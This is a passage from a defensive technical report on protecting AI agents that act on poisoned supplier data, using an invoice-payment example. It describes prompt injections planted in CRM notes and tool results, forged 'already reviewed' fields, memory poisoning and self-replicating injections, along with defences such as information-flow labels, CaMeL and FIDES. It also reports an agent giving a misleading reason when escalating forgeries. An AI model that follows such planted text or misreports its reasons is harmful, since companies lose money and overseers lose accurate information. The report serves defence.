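The input filter flagged 326 of the 935 hidden instructions and none of the 108 forgeries. The output check missed most of the forgeries because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It sent 14 of them to a person for review, but gave the real reason for only one. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. With random labels, the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks, but some attacks got through. Most of these added a false item to a list that the agent was totalling.

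The study assumes that the mail service, the website and the tools themselves are trustworthy, and that the attacker can write only ordinary content. An intruder inside a supplier isn't limited in that way, and one who can write to the real account-number field doesn't need to imitate it. The random code would be attached to the false number just as it would to a true one. Strict tracking would show that the number came from the CRM's bank-details field, but a company that lets its agent pay invoices has presumably set the software to trust that field. These defences therefore do very little against an intruder with a broad token, though they are useful when the token is narrow.

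Forged tool results are somewhat easier to deal with, because the agent's software logs which tools it has run. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that users have no sound way to tell a genuine tool result from one the model made up. A program could check the agent's claim to have reviewed something against that log. This would expose a review that never happened, whether an attacker or the model invented it.

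### Signatures and provenance records

Automated systems were acting on compromised sources long before language models. On 23 April 2013, intruders took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once it was clear the story was false. Trading programs that read headlines probably added to the fall, though it is hard to say by how much. Checking the sender would not have exposed the false report, because it came from the agency's real account.

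A digital signature has much the same limitation. To sign a record, the data vendor's software computes a hash of it and combines the hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. The manufacturer's software checks the result with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes the record after the vendor signs it, so the record is protected as it passes through other firms' systems. But the check still passes if an intruder changes the record before the vendor's software signs it.

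It therefore matters who signs. If the parts maker signed its own bank details with a key that only it held, an intruder at the data vendor could delete the details but couldn't replace them with new ones. The intruder could still send an old signed version, so the signature should also cover a date or version number. This is probably the best use of signatures against a breached supplier, but thousands of small firms would have to look after a private key. Many would lose it, or store it in the same email account that an invoice fraudster breaks into first.

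Provenance records also help, by showing who changed a value and when. Suppose the CRM's history shows that a product for logging calls has edited a bank account number. The product used a valid token but had no reason to change that field, so a simple rule could hold the change for review. The history is useful only if the attacker can't rewrite it, so it should be stored where neither the connector nor the supplier's ordinary administrators can edit it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists provenance controls among the defences for document collections. In their survey of run-time attacks, Yang and colleagues recommend that agents decide whether to run a tool based on its cryptographic provenance rather than on how relevant it seems to the model. That is good advice for tools, which seldom change, but a live record can be false even when its provenance shows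 who wrote it.

Software outside the model should do the checking. Choi and colleagues showed that a model easily misreads an author's name when it arrives as text, and Yang, Song and colleagues found that adding source details to a tool's results made agents only slightly more careful.

### Range checks and change checks

A range check rejects values that can't be right, such as a negative price or a risk rating of 140 on a scale of 100. Software should run this check even for mistakes that look obvious. In Yang, Song and colleagues' tests with a calculator program, models repeated 24.5% of results that were more than twice or less than half the right answer. But an attacker who knows the range can stay inside it. Similarly, the two check digits in an IBAN catch most typing errors, but they don't catch the substitution of an attacker's account, because that account is real and its check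 digits are valid.

A change check compares the new value with the previous one, which works well for bank details. The manufacturer keeps its own list of the account it last paid for each supplier, and any difference stops the payment. If it buys from 2,000 firms and 3% of them change banks each year, the check produces 60 alerts a year, or about five a month, which one person can handle properly. The list has to be somewhere the CRM's connectors can't reach, or the attacker will change it too. The check can't help with a new supplier, which has no previous account to compare.

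Prices are harder to check because they normally change. If the manufacturer flags only weekly changes of more than 5%, an attacker can raise a price by 2% a week without setting off an alert. After ten weeks, the price is about 22% too high (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). Comparing each price with the one from three months ago as well as last week's would catch this, but it would also cause more false alarms when market prices really change.

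The agent shouldn't be able to cancel these alerts itself. The false note about a bank migration was designed to make an agent cancel them based on text in the files it was meant to check. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed set of controls for agents, suggests a fixed rule requiring a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts.

### Waiting before accepting a change

A company can also treat a sensitive change as provisional. The new account number goes on file at once, but the agent can't send money to it for, say, 14 days. During that time the parts maker may notice a strange message, the supplier may announce a breach, or another customer may complain.

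How much a delay helps depends on how quickly somebody discovers the tampering. If people discover half of the remaining false changes each week, the share still undiscovered after d days is (1/2)^(d/7), so a 14-day delay would let through a quarter of them. That weekly rate is invented, and the known breaches are only a rough guide. Salesforce raised the alarm about Klue within about a day. Salesloft sent its first alert 11 days after the first known theft, so a seven-day delay would have ended before the alert, but a 14-day delay would not have. A few quiet edits might go unnoticed for much longer than the bulk downloads in those breaches.

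A delay does little good unless it triggers a check of the change. The simplest check is a phone call or letter to the parts maker, using contact details that the company had before the change. An attacker may change the phone number first, wait for that change to take effect, and then change the account number. Changes to contact details therefore need the same delay, and the company should send a notice of the change to the old address.

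The delay can inconvenience honest suppliers, whose money may arrive late or bounce from a closed account. That seems acceptable for bank details, but delaying a threat report about an attack already under way would make no sense, because information two weeks old is nearly worthless by then.

### Comparing a second source

The invoice agent already compares the number on the invoice with the number in the CRM, but this doesn't catch the forgery because the attacker wrote both. A second source is useful only if whoever falsified the first can't easily falsify the second.

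Suppose each of two sources gives a false account number 2% of the time, and the errors have nothing to do with each other. Both are false 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time, or 0.04%. Now suppose that both sources buy their data from the same upstream firm, and that this firm falsifies both of them 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases they fail independently as before. The chance that both are false is now

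0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0104, or about 1.04%,

which is 26 times as high. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared firm, and buying more sources that depend on it hardly reduces the risk, as the table shows.

| Number of sources | All false, if fully independent | All false, with a shared upstream firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.98% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 1.00% |

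For honest mistakes, even 0.04% is too high, because two clerks who each mistype an account number will almost never produce the same wrong number, and the comparison still catches the error. But an attacker who controls both sources will make them agree. The manufacturer therefore needs to know whether one break-in could change both, and the answer is often in contracts it has never seen. Two data vendors may buy from the same fourth party, or the CRM may copy its company details from the vendor every night, so that comparing the two only checks a record against its own copy.

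Disagreements between sources also take up people's time. If two independent sources are each wrong 2% of the time, exactly one is wrong in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92% of cases, so at 500 invoices a month somebody has to look into about 20 mismatches. The agent could settle them instead, but that would bring back the problem of models accepting text because it is worded confidently. One line of code can compare two account numbers, so there is no reason to use a language model for the comparison.

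Sources don't have to be electronic. Checking a signed paper contract from 2023 or calling someone the buyer knows at the parts maker is slow, but an attacker inside a CRM can't easily alter either source. For the traders of 2013, checking another news agency would have been enough.

### Retrieval that tolerates some false passages

Researchers have tried to build the comparison of sources into document retrieval. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RobustRAG, which keeps the retrieved passages apart so that a false one can't influence how the model reads the others.

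Suppose an agent asks about payment terms and the search returns ten passages. The software splits them into groups, perhaps one passage per group, and has the model answer the question from each group alone. Six answers are "30 days", three are that the passage doesn't help, and one, from a planted passage, is "7 days". The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, however often the planted passage repeats it. It then asks the model for a final answer based only on the keywords with high counts, without showing it the passages again. A second version builds the answer word by word, averaging the model's next-word predictions across the groups.

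Because each passage can affect only one group, the researchers can calculate the worst an attacker could do with a given number of false passages, whatever those passages contain. For some questions, the answer stays correct even in that worst case. RobustRAG could guarantee this for 38% of a set of questions about recent news. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, against 69% for ordinary retrieval, which guarantees nothing. In tests with actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, the attackers' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. The models were small or are now old (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5), but the counting argument doesn't depend on the model.

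The guarantee depends on the number of false passages, and Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one in ten. Useful honest passages have to outnumber the false ones. Otherwise, they say, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone. No such method can handle *PoisonedRAG*'s original setting, with five planted texts and a search that returns five. Newer proposals such as *PRA-RAG* (2026) and *RAGSentinel* (2026) also claim provable protection by combining evidence or looking for consensus, which requires an honest majority.

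One false passage in ten is a reasonable assumption for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to own most of the top results. It is a poor assumption for a breached supplier, because if all ten passages come from the same shared drive, an intruder who can edit the drive can change all ten. A company could adapt the method by grouping passages by supplier, so that each supplier gets one vote. If three suppliers held the relevant document, the answer would then stay correct if any one of them were compromised, but not if two of them had bought the document from the same compromised source.

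## Limiting what supplied data can make an agent do

Because model training, filters and second sources all let some poisoned content through, a company can also limit what an agent is able to do after reading it, and what an attacker can do with a supplier's access.

### Labels and a fixed check

One way to limit the agent is information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label for its origin that follows it through each step, and an ordinary program checks the labels before any sensitive action. The program uses only the labels, so persuasive wording in the data has no effect on it.

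Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied the idea to agents at Microsoft. In their simplest scheme, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. If z comes from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U.

Other labels list who may read an item. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both. Two rules then cover most cases. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. It may send data only to people listed on the data's label.

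Tracking untrusted data through a language model is difficult because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped an output. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the invoice agent has read one untrusted email, everything it does next counts as untrusted, so the program blocks every payment.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 avoid this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. In CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and colleagues, a "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A "quarantined" model reads outside content and extracts values from it, but has no tools. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a third component runs the plan, records where each value came from and checks the company's policy before each tool call. A poisoned CRM note can't add a step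 to the plan, because the privileged model never reads it.

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the text, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the planning model to see it. The planning model can also read the full text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the software blocks later consequential actions.

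The rules can differ between a tool's inputs. For a tool that sends messages, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. CaMeL is stricter by default and refuses any tool call with an input that contains untrusted data, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025).

### The invoice agent under a policy

Suppose the manufacturer writes a policy for its payment tool. The decision to pay must come from an employee's request, the account number must come from a trusted source, and an amount below €50,000 may come from the invoice. The manufacturer labels the CRM's bank-details field as trusted, and the invoice, the CRM's notes and the documents on the shared drive as untrusted.

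An employee asks the agent to pay the parts maker's invoice if the account numbers match. The planning model plans four steps: read the invoice, look up the account in the CRM, compare the two numbers, and pay the CRM account if they match. A program compares the numbers and returns only whether they match to the planning model. The amount, €48,200, passes from the invoice to the payment tool in a variable.

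This policy handles planted instructions well. If a CRM note contains an instruction to email a list of unpaid invoices to an outside address, the note stays in a variable. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can't send email. The policy also handles a forged invoice with the attacker's account number, because the number doesn't match the one in the CRM. If the agent tried to pay that account anyway, the software would block the payment because the number came from the invoice.

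Checking an invoice's account number against the CRM fails when the attacker has used a stolen token to change the number in the CRM and sent an invoice with the same number. The invoice then matches the trusted field, so the software allows the payment. The manufacturer could label the CRM's bank details as untrusted, but the software would then refuse the real account number too, and the agent couldn't pay anyone.

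Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *ROPE* that they ran into the same problem in their tests. ROPE, a newer system, adapts its rules to each request. Before the task starts, a model that reads only trusted information selects which sources may supply each sensitive input. These can be the user's request, a sender the user named and whose identity the platform has verified, or the user's own protected records. When the agent proposes an action, a program checks that each restricted value appears in full in an allowed source.

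In one test, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions in the bill. The payee's IBAN appeared only in the bill. ROPE refused the payment, although no attack was under way. It would also have refused an attacker's IBAN there, because a check on origin can't distinguish a true value from a false one if both would come from the same place. Refusals of this kind accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had refused an action.

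### Security and completed tasks

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies switched on. However, they labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. The result therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing which fields attackers will use.

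The policies also stop some legitimate work. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of the blocked tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, much as the invoice agent has to follow the payment policy on the shared drive.

Published task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller give its original rate on AgentDojo as 67%. Other teams later measured lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97 tasks completed, and *Kairos* (2026) reports averages between 37% and 41%. These teams ran CaMeL in their own set-ups, which may explain part of the gap. Their security results were similar, with none of 629 attacks succeeding in the *SecureClaw* test and an average of at most 0.4% succeeding in the *Kairos* tests.

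Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates how well systems that plan in advance perform, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require one. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the 60. The table compares results from several tests, with a dash for tests that measured only task completion.

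| Tasks | Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Completed without the defence | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking | GPT-4o | FIDES | 0% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 53.3% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | ROPE | 0.3% | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | CaMeL | – | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | CaMeL | – | 88.4% | 67.0% |
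| AssetOpsBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | CaMeL | – | 64.3% | 20.5% |

The AssetOpsBench figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which found that more capable models tend to lose less under CaMeL. The trend is uneven, since Claude Fable 5 lost 21 percentage points and GPT-5.5 lost only five. Because there were only 112 tasks, most of these rates could be off by six to nine points either way.

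A fixed plan suits the invoice agent better than the AgentDyn results suggest, because paying an invoice takes much the same steps every time. The manufacturer could write the plan itself and use a model only to read the invoices. A fixed plan would limit an agent that answers customers' questions much more.

Some attacks get past these systems even when the labels are right. The forged fields that Choi and colleagues tested worked 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal policies. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks whether untrusted data influenced which step the agent took, did stop them.

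In Ma and colleagues' main tests, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the policy allowed. ROPE's rules for payment tools restrict the recipient but not the amount, so a false price in a contract could make the agent overpay the right company. A policy on tool calls also won't stop an agent from repeating a false risk rating to a manager who then drops a good supplier.

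### Which label to give a supplier

None of these tests covers a trusted supplier that an attacker has breached. Ma and colleagues assume that attackers can't write to the user's protected records or tamper with tools and their descriptions. FIDES and CaMeL likewise treat the tools as trusted. These assumptions fail if an intruder controls a supplier's MCP server or can edit CRM bank details that the company has labelled as trusted.

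*CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains that individual fields can have different labels and that a label can depend on who wrote the content, so a company doesn't have to give a whole supplier one label. For example, a calendar entry's description may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did. Similarly, the manufacturer could trust a bank account number only if a finance employee made the last edit. Another option is to trust only numbers that match its own list of accounts it has already paid. The table shows how each choice would affect the example payment.

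| Label on the CRM's bank details | Honest invoice | Attacker edits the field with a stolen connector token | Attacker edits the field from inside the CRM provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusted | Agent pays | Agent pays the attacker | Agent pays the attacker |
| Always untrusted | Software blocks payment | Software blocks payment | Software blocks payment |
| Trusted if a finance employee made the last edit | Agent pays | Software blocks payment | Agent pays the attacker if the edit history is forged too |
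| Trusted if it matches the manufacturer's own list | Agent pays, unless the account is new or changed | Software blocks payment | Software blocks payment |

The manufacturer's own list works best for payments, but the company has no such list for market prices or threat reports. For those, it can label the data vendor's records as trusted for small decisions and untrusted for large ones. For example, the agent might reorder €500 of screws at the vendor's price but need approval for a €200,000 steel contract. A breach would still do harm, but only up to a limit the company has chosen.

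Labels can also get lost. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the agent copies an account number from an invoice into the CRM on Monday, on Tuesday it may treat the number as trusted CRM data. ROPE prevents this by letting the agent write a value to a protected record only if the value would pass the checks for every later use of that record.

### Restricting what a token can do

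The permissions on a supplier's token, not labels, restrict an attacker who uses it to write to the CRM, but companies often set those permissions too broadly. In their survey of run-time attacks, Yang and colleagues note that agents also often get broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that they can finish their tasks. It makes sense to apply the same restrictions to an agent's tokens and to those that outside products hold.

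**Read-only and limited-write tokens.** A product that only prepares briefings should get a token that can read but not write. If a product has to write, the company can limit it to certain fields where the CRM allows it. With a token that can add call notes but not edit bank details, an attacker couldn't enter a false account number in the bank details, but could still plant an instruction in a note.

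A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old backup. Short lifetimes help much less during a live breach, because a thief can change an account number with a single request and may also have the refresh token. Some services replace the refresh token each time a product uses it and cancel the old one. If the thief and the product both try to use the same refresh token, the service can detect the reuse and revoke access.

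Unlike an ordinary token, a **token bound to one client** works only with a private key that stays with the approved product. Under DPoP, an internet standard from 2023, the product uses the key to sign a short proof for each request, and the receiving service checks that the proof matches the token. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof.

The CRM can accept a product's token only from a list of that product's server addresses. This would probably have blocked the requests in the Klue theft. The list has to be narrow, because if it includes a cloud provider's whole address range, an attacker can rent a server in that range and use the token from there.

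Token binding and address allowlists stop a thief from using a stolen token elsewhere. They don't stop an intruder who can run code on the supplier's own servers, as the Klue attacker could, because requests from those servers come from an approved address and the intruder can usually get them signed correctly.

| Restriction | Thief uses a copied token elsewhere | Intruder runs code inside the supplier |
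|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Stops changes, allows theft | Stops changes, allows theft |
| Write access to a few fields | Limits which records can change | Limits which records can change |
| Short lifetime | Limits the time, unless the thief has the refresh token | Has little effect |
| Token bound to a private key | Stops the thief, unless the key is stolen too | Has little effect |
| Allowed addresses | Stops the thief | Has little effect |

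Limiting write access is therefore the most useful of these measures against context poisoning, because it still works after an attacker has taken over the product that holds the token. It does not stop a data vendor from sending false records from its own database, because the vendor needs no token to change that data.

### Separating agents that read from agents that pay

The manufacturer can also split the work between two agents. The first reads invoices, notes and contracts but can't pay anyone or send anything outside the company. It fills in a form with the supplier's ID number, the invoice number, the amount and the due date. The second can make payments but sees only the form.

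Restricting the format of the data that passes between agents matters as much as separating the agents. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's advice to the US government, warns that an agent with few permissions can induce a more privileged one to carry out sensitive operations. If the agent that reads invoices can send free text to the agent that pays them, a planted instruction such as "already reviewed, no approval needed" can travel along with the invoice. A field that accepts only a number or a date can't carry that sentence. Software outside both agents should check the format, and an ordinary program could replace the paying agent.

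The separation limits the damage from planted instructions, but a stolen supplier token still works, and a false account number still fits the form. The reading agent should therefore not supply the account number, which the payment program can look up by supplier number in a list that only the finance department can edit. A daily limit also caps the loss. If it were €100,000, an attacker could divert at most two payments of €48,200 a day.

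### When a person approves the action

When the software blocks an action, it can ask a person to decide. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to approve them without thinking. They built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies in advance so it can look for a route that needs no approval. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, Prudentia needed a person about 19 times across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 37 times for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini and no human help, it completed 59.1% of the tasks, against 50.1% for FIDES. *APPA* (2026) instead searches automatically for a permitted alternative after the software has blocked a step.

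Prudentia can also ask the person to endorse a piece of data once and then treat it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This saves time but makes a careless decision more harmful. Someone who skims the email and misses a planted eleventh job has authorised that one too. The researchers count no successful attacks on Prudentia in AgentDojo, but they assume that a person would notice and reject every malicious action.

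Human approval probably won't catch a false account number. Suppose the approval screen shows "Pay €48,200 to the parts maker. The invoice and the CRM agree." The attacker wrote the account number in both, so the match doesn't show that it is correct. The agent's explanation doesn't help, because the agent read the same false record. If the person opened the CRM to check, they would see the false number again.

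For the approval to mean anything, the approver needs information that the attacker couldn't have changed. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, should display the following:

- the exact account number and amount that the payment tool will receive
- the account that the manufacturer last paid for this supplier, taken from its own bank records
- the origin of the new number, and who changed it and when, from a log that the CRM's connectors can't edit
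- a phone number for the supplier that the manufacturer had on file before the change

Kolluri and colleagues similarly suggest showing the data's labels and origin in approval requests, but they leave the design to future work. A message such as "This account is different from the one we paid in March" gives the approver a reason to stop and call the supplier. For a supplier with no payment history, the approver has to confirm the account through a contact that didn't come from the CRM or the invoice.

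The approval should also cover only what the person saw. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, can tie an approval to an exact recipient and limit it to one use. Otherwise an agent could get approval to pay one account and then pay another, or pay the same one twice.

Employees can check payments more carefully when fewer need approval. If the manufacturer handles 500 invoices a month and each check takes five minutes, approving every payment would take about 42 hours. If the software requires approval only for new and changed accounts, there may be ten cases a month, and the finance department can spend half an hour on each. Tallam and Miller propose a similar division by risk, in which an agent can read low-risk data freely, needs a quick confirmation to change the user's own files if untrusted data is involved, and needs multi-factor approval for bank transfers.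 Multi-factor approval proves that the right employee approved the transfer, but the employee still needs independent evidence that the account belongs to the parts maker.

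## How poisoned content persists and how to remove it

Labels, narrow tokens and approvals reduce the harm a false record can do, but some false records will still reach an agent before anyone notices. Even if the supplier corrects its own copy within minutes, the agent may already have copied the false value to several other places that the correction doesn't reach.

### Copies of a corrected record

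Suppose an attacker uses a stolen connector token on Monday morning to change the parts maker's account number in the manufacturer's CRM. That afternoon the agent pays the €48,200 invoice to the attacker. It saves a note in its memory ("parts maker's account ends in 4471, matched on Monday"), writes a payment summary to the shared drive, and closes a ticket that includes the number. On Wednesday the CRM provider revokes the token and restores the correct number. The table shows where the false number may remain.

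| Copy | How the false number got there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache (a temporary store that saves repeating requests) | The connector kept the CRM's answer from Monday | Waiting for it to expire, or clearing it |
| Search index | Software indexed the payment summary overnight | Correcting the summary and rebuilding the index |
| Agent's memory | The agent saved a note | Finding and deleting the note |
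| Weekly report | Another agent condensed the payment summary | Writing the report again from correct data |
| Tickets and emails | The agent pasted the number in | Correcting them by hand |
| Accounting system | The agent filled in the "last paid account" field | Restoring the earlier value |

A cached copy is usually replaced within hours or days, but the other copies can last for years. The accounting entry may be the most dangerous, because its edit history names the manufacturer's own agent, so it looks like the company's own data. If the manufacturer checks new payments against that field, the check will accept the false number and reject the right one. The manufacturer therefore has to keep its list of paid accounts where neither its agents nor the connectors can change it.

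*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can reappear after an apparent clean-up, because deleting the visible entry leaves summaries, indexes and other copies in place. A company could delete these too if it knew which ones came from the bad record, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that summarising often destroys that information.

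### Memory poisoning

Many agents save facts, preferences and past results between tasks, because a model's context is too small to hold everything. Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store something false or malicious that it will recall in a later task. The memory software can increase the harm by rewording what it stores. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's onboarding document in which an attacker has planted a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the expiry date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

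*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long one poisoned item keeps working. The researchers joined AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and messaging tasks into sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session started with an empty context, but changes to files and accounts carried over. They added a malicious instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again, so the instruction could affect later sessions only through the agent's memory. In the banking tasks, for example, the instruction was to transfer $10 to a certain account.

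The tests covered five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna, first using a plain instruction and then one that another model had tuned to each memory system. The table covers sequences of up to 35 sessions within one kind of work. The last column shows how often a copy appeared in sessions where the memory system returned poisoned text. A copy is any poisoned entry that the system wrote or rewrote after the first session.

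| Memory system | Later tasks with the attacker's action, plain instruction | Later tasks with the attacker's action, tuned instruction | Poisoned retrievals that included a copy, tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 63% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 52% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 37% |

The last column matters most for a clean-up. With A-MEM, deleting the original entry would have left at least one poisoned copy in nearly two-thirds of those retrievals.

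In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect faded with four of the memory systems but didn't disappear. With Letta, the agent still took the attacker's action in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta always keeps some core notes in the context. How many weeks that represents depends on how busy the agent is.

A memory that already holds many legitimate records is harder to poison. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, the attacker's action occurred in 5% of later tasks with Memora and in none with Letta, but it occurred at least once in 45% of Memora's sequences. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also found that existing correct memories protect an agent, and that with enough of them, attacks on a Llama model stopped working. An agent that has paid the parts maker correctly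 for years may be safer than one dealing with a new supplier.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) planted invented facts about the user rather than instructions like those in *MemoryDojo*. One such fact was that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers hid text in documents to make six models save these facts. When the facts were meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.4 saved them 97% of the time and GPT-5.5 91.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 6.5%.

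They then placed such facts in memory and gave the agents new tasks. When the task was related to the fact, the memory system returned it at least 94% of the time, and the agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. For unrelated tasks, the system returned the fact 13% to 18% of the time. This helps an attacker who has planted an account number, because the agent will look for it when the next invoice arrives. For related tasks, the whole attack, from document to action, succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model.

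In two other sets of tests, attacks succeeded about half the time overall. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, and 50.3% of the attacks led to the intended harm. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.5% and finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

The security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a note of whether a user confirmed it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the software holds the new one until the user decides. This would probably catch a changed account number if the old one was in memory. Recording the source would also help with the clean-up, since someone could search for every memory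 that came from the CRM.

### When one agent's output becomes another's input

The weekly report in the example came from a second agent, which never opened the CRM. In their survey of run-time attacks, Yang and colleagues call this kind of transfer the "Viral Agent Loop". Agent A reads a malicious text P and uses a tool to write something that contains P. Agent B later retrieves what A wrote, so P enters B's context too. If B also writes P somewhere, the loop continues. This requires no software flaw, because each agent uses permissions it legitimately has.

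Yang and colleagues rely on earlier work for their evidence, chiefly Morris II, an experiment in which an email agent leaked data and forwarded the malicious text to other agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) later tested chains of up to five transfers. When its malicious text moved as a fixed link or file, which no model could reword, it completed more than four transfers on average. Once the text was in an agent's file of standing instructions, it survived all five restarts in every trial.

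Whether such a text keeps spreading depends on how many agents each carrier reaches. *Mind Viruses* (2026) explains that if each contact passes the text on with probability p, it tends to spread further when agents meet more than 1/p others. At p = 16%, that means more than six. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected early each infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. About half of the infected agents passed nothing on, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the spread. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, so a company should probably start its clean-up with the stores that most of its agents read.

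In June 2026, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that its own models could pass on self-replicating prompt injections. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes an email that told an assistant to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole message so that a scheduling system could index it. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the instruction to the next reader. OpenAI now trains its models against this behaviour. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls.

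| Kind of spread | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent forwards a malicious instruction by email | Shown in experiments, including OpenAI's |
| An instruction passes through several agents in a row | Shown in experiments, up to five transfers |
| An instruction spreads through a large group of agents | Shown in simulation |
| Agents gradually contaminate shared wikis and code repositories | Proposed by Yang and colleagues without a test |
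| A criminal uses such a text against real companies | No known case |

All of these experiments used instructions that told agents to pass them on. A false account number contains no such instruction, but agents copy account numbers exactly as part of their work. It may therefore spread quite well inside one company, although nobody seems to have measured this. It would probably not spread to other companies, because few agents have a reason to send one supplier's bank details to another firm.

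Yang and colleagues propose, but did not test, having software mark everything derived from outside text and block an agent from writing it anywhere until a person approves. The proposal resembles the labels in FIDES. It would also delay a lot of ordinary work, since updating records from outside documents is much of what companies use agents for.

### Detecting tampering and tracing its effects

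The most useful log ties each action to the items the agent read before it. For the payment on Monday, it would hold:

- the time, the agent's version and the exact tool call
- the identifier, source and retrieval time of every record, passage and memory in the context
- the value of each important field as the agent received it, or a hash of the item and a saved copy
- everything the agent wrote afterwards, including notes in its own memory

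The log should save the value as well as the record's identifier, because the CRM will show the correct number by the time anyone investigates. Like the CRM's edit history, the log needs protection from changes, including the agent's.

Such a log can't show that a record was false, so it becomes useful only after a supplier, customer or employee reports a problem. It also shows what was in the context but not what influenced the model, so a search will turn up some actions that the false record didn't affect. It also misses employees who looked up the number themselves.

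An unusual number of changes in a supplier's data can be a sign of poisoning. The manufacturer expects about five changed bank accounts a month, so forty in one morning would be a clear warning. However, counting changes won't reveal an attacker who alters one account number using a token that often edits bank details, or one who leaves the database alone and alters only the answers sent to agents.

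The manufacturer can also add some invented firms to the CRM as test records, with account numbers that nobody has a reason to change, and have a program check them every hour. Any change means that someone has tampered with the data or made a mistake. The payment tool must refuse to pay these firms, or the manufacturer could lose money.

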